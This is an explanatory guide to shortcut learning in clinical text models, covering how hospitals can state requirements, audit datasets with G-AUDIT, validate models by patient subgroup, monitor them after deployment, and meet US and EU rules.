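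In some experiments, reducing reliance on shortcuts barely lowered performance. The kidney injury model scored no worse without the timestamp. On restaurant reviews without the added correlation, weighting and rewriting each lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.84. Backdoor adjustment on SHAC caused a small but real drop in performance, and only when the hospitals' rates were further apart than in training.

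A remedy can also lower accuracy through side effects. Downsampling discards notes, rewriting them introduces errors, and an adversarial method may erase useful information. A developer cannot judge the cue's value from these losses, which a larger dataset or a better version of the remedy could reduce. If the held-out score falls, the developer should therefore try a second remedy before concluding that the failure is structural.

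Whether losing accuracy by reducing reliance on a shortcut matters to patients depends on the task. When a model extracts a diagnosis from a discharge summary, the patient's gender improves accuracy only by helping the model guess where the note is unclear. When a model predicts outcomes, ignoring a genuine sign of risk, such as admission through the emergency room, would make it underestimate the risk of patients with that sign for as long as they remain at higher risk.

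## Deploying a clinical text model

No training method or prompt reliably removes every shortcut, so a hospital has to find out how the remaining ones would affect its own patients. A hospital might, for example, want a model to read social histories and record whether each patient uses drugs. It would need to write down its requirements before running the model, because a test can only check requirements that have been stated.

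### Stating the required behaviour

A target such as "95% accuracy" would let a model pass by using a shortcut. Requirements for the drug-use model could be more specific:

- It reports drug use only when the note documents it, whether or not the patient drinks or smokes.
- Swapping the patient's gender changes no more answers than a harmless rewording does.
- Its false positive rate is at most 10% in every group of patients large enough to measure.
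- It finds at least 90% of documented drug use, so it cannot pass by reporting none.

The hospital should set these numbers before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved. How strict they should be depends on how the answers will be used. A false report adds a minute of work if a nurse checks each answer against the note, but it could affect how staff treat the patient for years if software copies the answers straight into the record.

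For outcome prediction, the hospital also has to state when the model will run, who will use the prediction and what information the model may draw on.

### Auditing the data with G-AUDIT

The next step is to look for attributes that predict the label, such as the department or the patient's sex. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, propose a procedure for this called G-AUDIT. It examines a dataset, so a developer can use it before training a model. It gives each attribute A two scores. The first is utility, or how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

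utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In SHAC, where drug use is about twice as common in the Washington sections as in those from MIMIC-III, the uncertainty about drug use is 0.905 bits for a section from an unknown hospital and averages 0.867 bits for one from a known hospital. The hospital's utility is the difference, 0.038 bits, before an adjustment that G-AUDIT makes for the number of categories. With equal numbers of notes and rates of 80% and 20%, it would be 0.278 bits.

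The second score is detectability, or how well a model can infer the attribute from the text. The auditor splits the notes into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and tests it on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the auditor calculates how much the predictions reveal about the true attribute. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures. For example, even if drug use differs between two wards, a model can't exploit that difference if it can't infer the ward from the note.

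A program may guess an attribute, such as the hospital, from signs of the label in the text. If drug use is more common at one hospital, a mention of heroin is a clue to the hospital even if both hospitals write in the same style. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate guessing model for each label when the patient's condition shapes the text. This correction would create false associations if the label instead depended on the text. For example, among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in general.

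Drenkow and colleagues tested the procedure on 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins medical records that might contain stigmatising language. For example, the word "claims" casts doubt on the patient in "the patient claims to brush their teeth 2x daily", but not in a remark about insurance claims. The three tasks covered the patient's credibility or obstinacy, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. A BERT model received only ten words on either side of the keyword.

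In the compliance and appearance tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed the specialty signal, and deleting gender words from the passages would probably have left much of that signal in place. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

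In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, so sex is an unlikely shortcut in this dataset. However, sex was easier to detect from the text than any attribute in the other two tasks, so it could become a shortcut if a developer added notes in which the label was more common for one sex.

The scores are hard to translate into a risk for patients, so Drenkow and colleagues add an optional calibration. They insert an artificial marker, which could be a single extra token in a text, that agrees with the label to a chosen degree. They then train a model and test it on data in which the marker points to the wrong label. For skin images, a marker about as useful as the year of the photograph (a utility of 0.052) lowered the AUROC by about 0.2. A small utility score can therefore matter, although this is a worst case because the marker is always detectable and the test completely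 reverses its meaning.

G-AUDIT can only examine recorded attributes, so it cannot flag a note's author or template if the data doesn't include them. Experts also have to judge each flagged attribute, because good evidence of disease scores high on both measures too. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't audit the training notes, but it can audit its own test notes. If an attribute predicts the label in those notes, testing on them would hide the model's use of that attribute as a shortcut.

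### Testing the exact version

A hospital should run its stress tests on the exact system it will use, including the model, the prompt, the order of the permitted labels, the sampling settings, the cut-off, and any software that selects parts of the note. Equally accurate versions can rely on different cues, so a vendor's results for an earlier version are only a guide to what the hospital should test.

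When the vendor releases an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same notes and count the changes in both directions. Suppose that among 1,000 notes the new version corrects 35 errors and makes 25 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, gives

(35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) = 1.67,

which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the improvement could easily be chance. Someone should still read the 25 notes with new errors. If 20 of them concern patients who drink, the update may have strengthened the very shortcut that the hospital wanted to avoid.

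### Why an average misleads

Local validation means scoring the model on the hospital's own notes, and the hospital should report the scores separately for each group of patients. A fine-tuned model described earlier falsely reported drug use in 32.4% of the notes that mentioned drinking and 12.2% of the others. If a share s of the patients without drug use are drinkers, the overall false positive rate is

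0.324s + 0.122(1 − s) = 0.122 + 0.202s.

The table applies this to 1,000 patients who use no drugs. The patient mixes and the 45% error rate in the last row are invented.

| Clinic | Drinkers | False reports, drinkers | False reports, others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 300 | 97.2 | 85.4 | 182.6 |
| Second clinic | 800 | 259.2 | 24.4 | 283.6 |
| First clinic later, with fewer drinkers and a worse model | 190 | 85.5 | 98.8 | 184.3 |

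The model wrongly flags about 183 patients in the first clinic and 284 in the second, although the model is the same. A hospital that relied on the first clinic's average of 18% would underestimate the error rate in the second. In the last row, an update has raised the error rate among drinkers from 32.4% to 45%, but the average has barely moved because fewer drinkers now attend.

Measuring the groups separately takes more labelled notes. With 100 drinkers who use no drugs, the 95% margin of error around 32.4% is about 9 percentage points. If 30% of patients who use no drugs drink, a random sample needs about 330 such patients to include 100 drinkers. The hospital should choose the notes at random or correct for how it chose them, because a sample with too many difficult cases would otherwise give the wrong overall rates.

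Recall takes much more work to measure when the condition is rare. In the regional hospital where Rozova and colleagues tested their self-harm detector, 1.7% of emergency patients had harmed themselves. A random sample would need about 5,900 notes to contain 100 cases, and reading them at a minute per note would take 98 hours. Checking only the notes that the model flags takes far less time, but it measures precision and doesn't find missed cases. At the recall and precision measured there, the model would flag about 175 of 10,000 notes, and the other 9,825 would contain about 46 missed cases, or one in 214.

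### A silent run before use

Old notes can differ from those the model will receive in daily use. The next step is therefore a silent run, in which the model processes notes as staff write them but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. A silent run can reveal that a section is still empty when the model runs, or that doctors add the decisive sentence only at discharge. It also makes the test less dependent on hindsight.

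For outcome prediction, the silent run also provides a baseline that the hospital cannot obtain later. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom will deteriorate without extra treatment, so its precision is 40%. If doctors then act on the warnings and prevent 20 of these deteriorations, the measured precision falls to 20%, although the model is as good as before. A monitoring team without the earlier figure might wrongly conclude that the model had failed.

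A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to a model. For example, Elish and Watkins, cited by Petersen and colleagues, studied a hospital's use of Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system did not fit the existing procedures and hierarchies, so nurses had to do considerable extra work to make it usable, including passing its unexplained risk scores on to doctors. In a review of medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) call for studies of workflow and of the effect on patients, in addition to prospective validation and subgroup analysis.

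### Monitoring after changes

A deployed model should be retested after a new note template, a model update or a change in billing codes. A change in billing codes matters when the hospital uses them as labels, because it can raise or lower the measured error rate even if the model and the patients stay the same.

The hospital can look for some warning signs without labels by tracking the share of notes that the model marks positive in each department. If that share doubles on one ward in the week a new template arrives, someone should read notes from that ward. A stable share is only weak evidence that the model still works, since new false positives may offset true positives that the model has begun to miss.

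A small random sample of labelled notes partly fills this gap, but slowly. With 50 notes a month from drinkers without drug use, the margin of error around 32.4% is 13 percentage points for one month and 7.5 for a quarter. Monthly figures would mostly reflect chance, so quarterly scores are better, like those that revealed the self-harm detector's decline.

Medicare's WISeR pilot shows the value of recording what human reviewers change. The pilot uses AI in six US states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), which draws on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that clinician review raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. In the first three months,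 Medicare's administrators also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

The 22 points do not measure the software's error rate, because it may leave a request unapproved simply to pass it to a person. The figures also cannot show how many approvals were wrong or whether a shortcut caused any of the reversals. Nonalgorithmic does not say whether the software reads clinical notes. To investigate a shortcut, a hospital would need to record the number of reversals, the reason for each one, and the patient's group.

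### US rules

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a clinical text model depends first on whether the model is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from that definition, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition for this exclusion is that the software should let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so they need not rely mainly on the software (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

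This condition offers only partial protection against shortcuts. If a model flags drug use and highlights a sentence about heroin, a doctor can check the sentence. But if a risk score is high partly because the note follows one department's template, the doctor may see a list of plausible symptoms and have no way to detect the template's influence.

The FDA loosened its approach to medical software in January 2026. It will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

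Manufacturers have broader duties for software that does count as a device. They must specify its intended use, manage risks, validate it and monitor it after sale. Petersen and colleagues concluded in 2022 that existing law required robustness and nondiscrimination, though often "to an uncertain degree", and that auditors differed in their methods and rigour. A manufacturer could therefore obtain approval without running the stress test that would expose a shortcut.

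Separate certification rules cover health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, intended patients, known risks, and plans for validation and monitoring. Developers have also had to apply risk management to these tools. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

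The change is part of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5 and issued by ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC's proposal described one revision as fully removing the AI "model card" requirements, and Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule eliminates them. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule generally takes effect on 28 December, and a few amendments follow on 1 January 2027.

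ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Some public commenters weakened the first reason by pointing out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. They would need to know, for example, that a developer trained a model on data from one intensive-care unit. Many decision-support tools also fall outside FDA's review, so Nonalgorithmic argues that hospitals should now write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update.

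### The EU AI Act and reporting standards

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers, but its main requirements for medical software do not yet apply. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people and to consider the setting where the system will be used. The requirement to consider the setting is directly relevant to a model trained at one hospital and sold to another, though the Act leaves the choice of tests largely open.

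An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law. Medical devices belong to the second group, whose earlier deadline was 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. National Law Review cautions against treating the amendment as a general pause, and medical device law still applies.

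The same amendment may make subgroup tests easier. To compare error rates by ethnicity, for example, a developer has to process sensitive personal data, which EU privacy law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

Reporting standards are voluntary guidelines on what researchers should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for studies of large language models in health care. Baydili and colleagues describe CONSORT-AI, which covers clinical trial reports, SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial protocols, and FUTURE-AI, which includes fairness and robustness among its principles for the whole life of a system. A hospital can learn from a complete report which patients and which model version a study tested, but not how the model will perform on the hospital's own notes. A model can also fail in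 a study that follows a checklist closely.

### The cost of testing and the cost of delay

Few hospitals can afford to test every model and every update thoroughly. Labelling is often the largest expense. Spasic and Nenadic found studies in which researchers labelled only a tiny part of their text, such as 500 of 188,843 documents. In June 2026, US health leaders reported that the sector wanted the government's help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

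Some tests need much less manual labelling than others. For deaths and readmissions, the label eventually appears in the patient's record. A swap test on an extraction task needs no labels, because the model should give the same answer before and after the swap, but someone has to check that the swaps left the facts unchanged. Hospitals could also share invented test notes, which contain no patient data, and save their labelling budget for the groups that an audit has flagged.

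Waiting has a cost too. Petersen and colleagues mention the argument that hospitals have a moral responsibility to offer improved treatments when they can. Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how likely it is to find a serious fault, and on how long that fault would otherwise go unnoticed. In a simple model, testing helps more patients than it harms if

p × h × T > (1 − p) × b × d,

where p is the chance that the model has a serious fault that the test would find, h is the number of patients the fault would harm each month, and T is the number of months before anyone would notice. On the other side, b is the number of patients a sound model would help each month, and d is the delay in months.

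Suppose p is 10%, h is 20, T is 12 and b is 10. On average, testing then spares 24 patients, while a two-month delay deprives 18 of the model's help. With a three-month delay, 27 would lose that help, and the hospital would do better to start at once. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hospital with better monitoring needs shorter tests. If monitoring would reveal the fault in 6 months instead of 12, testing first would spare only 12 patients, so even a two-month delay would be too long. For shortcuts, T may well be large, because the usual average scores do not reveal them.

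Clinicians use shortcuts too. The stigmatising passages in the Johns Hopkins records show that a patient's notes can carry a clinician's prejudice, and the medical students in *The MedPerturb Dataset* also seemed to react to a patient's tone. A hospital should therefore compare the model with its current practice on the same cases. If staff now miss half of the documented drug use, a model with a known flaw may still be an improvement.

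A comparison between a clinical text model and doctors has to cover more than the average error rate. Doctors differ in their habits, and a colleague may correct a mistake, whereas a model applies the same shortcut at every hospital that uses it. But a hospital can measure the shortcut by running the model on thousands of altered notes, which it could not do with a doctor.

A clinician who checks the output may miss the model's errors by relying on the same shortcut. For example, a doctor who expects drinkers to use drugs may be more likely to accept a false report of drug use when the patient drinks. The hospital can test for this by giving reviewers a set of notes with known errors in the model's output, equally common among drinkers and other patients, and comparing the share of errors they catch in each group.
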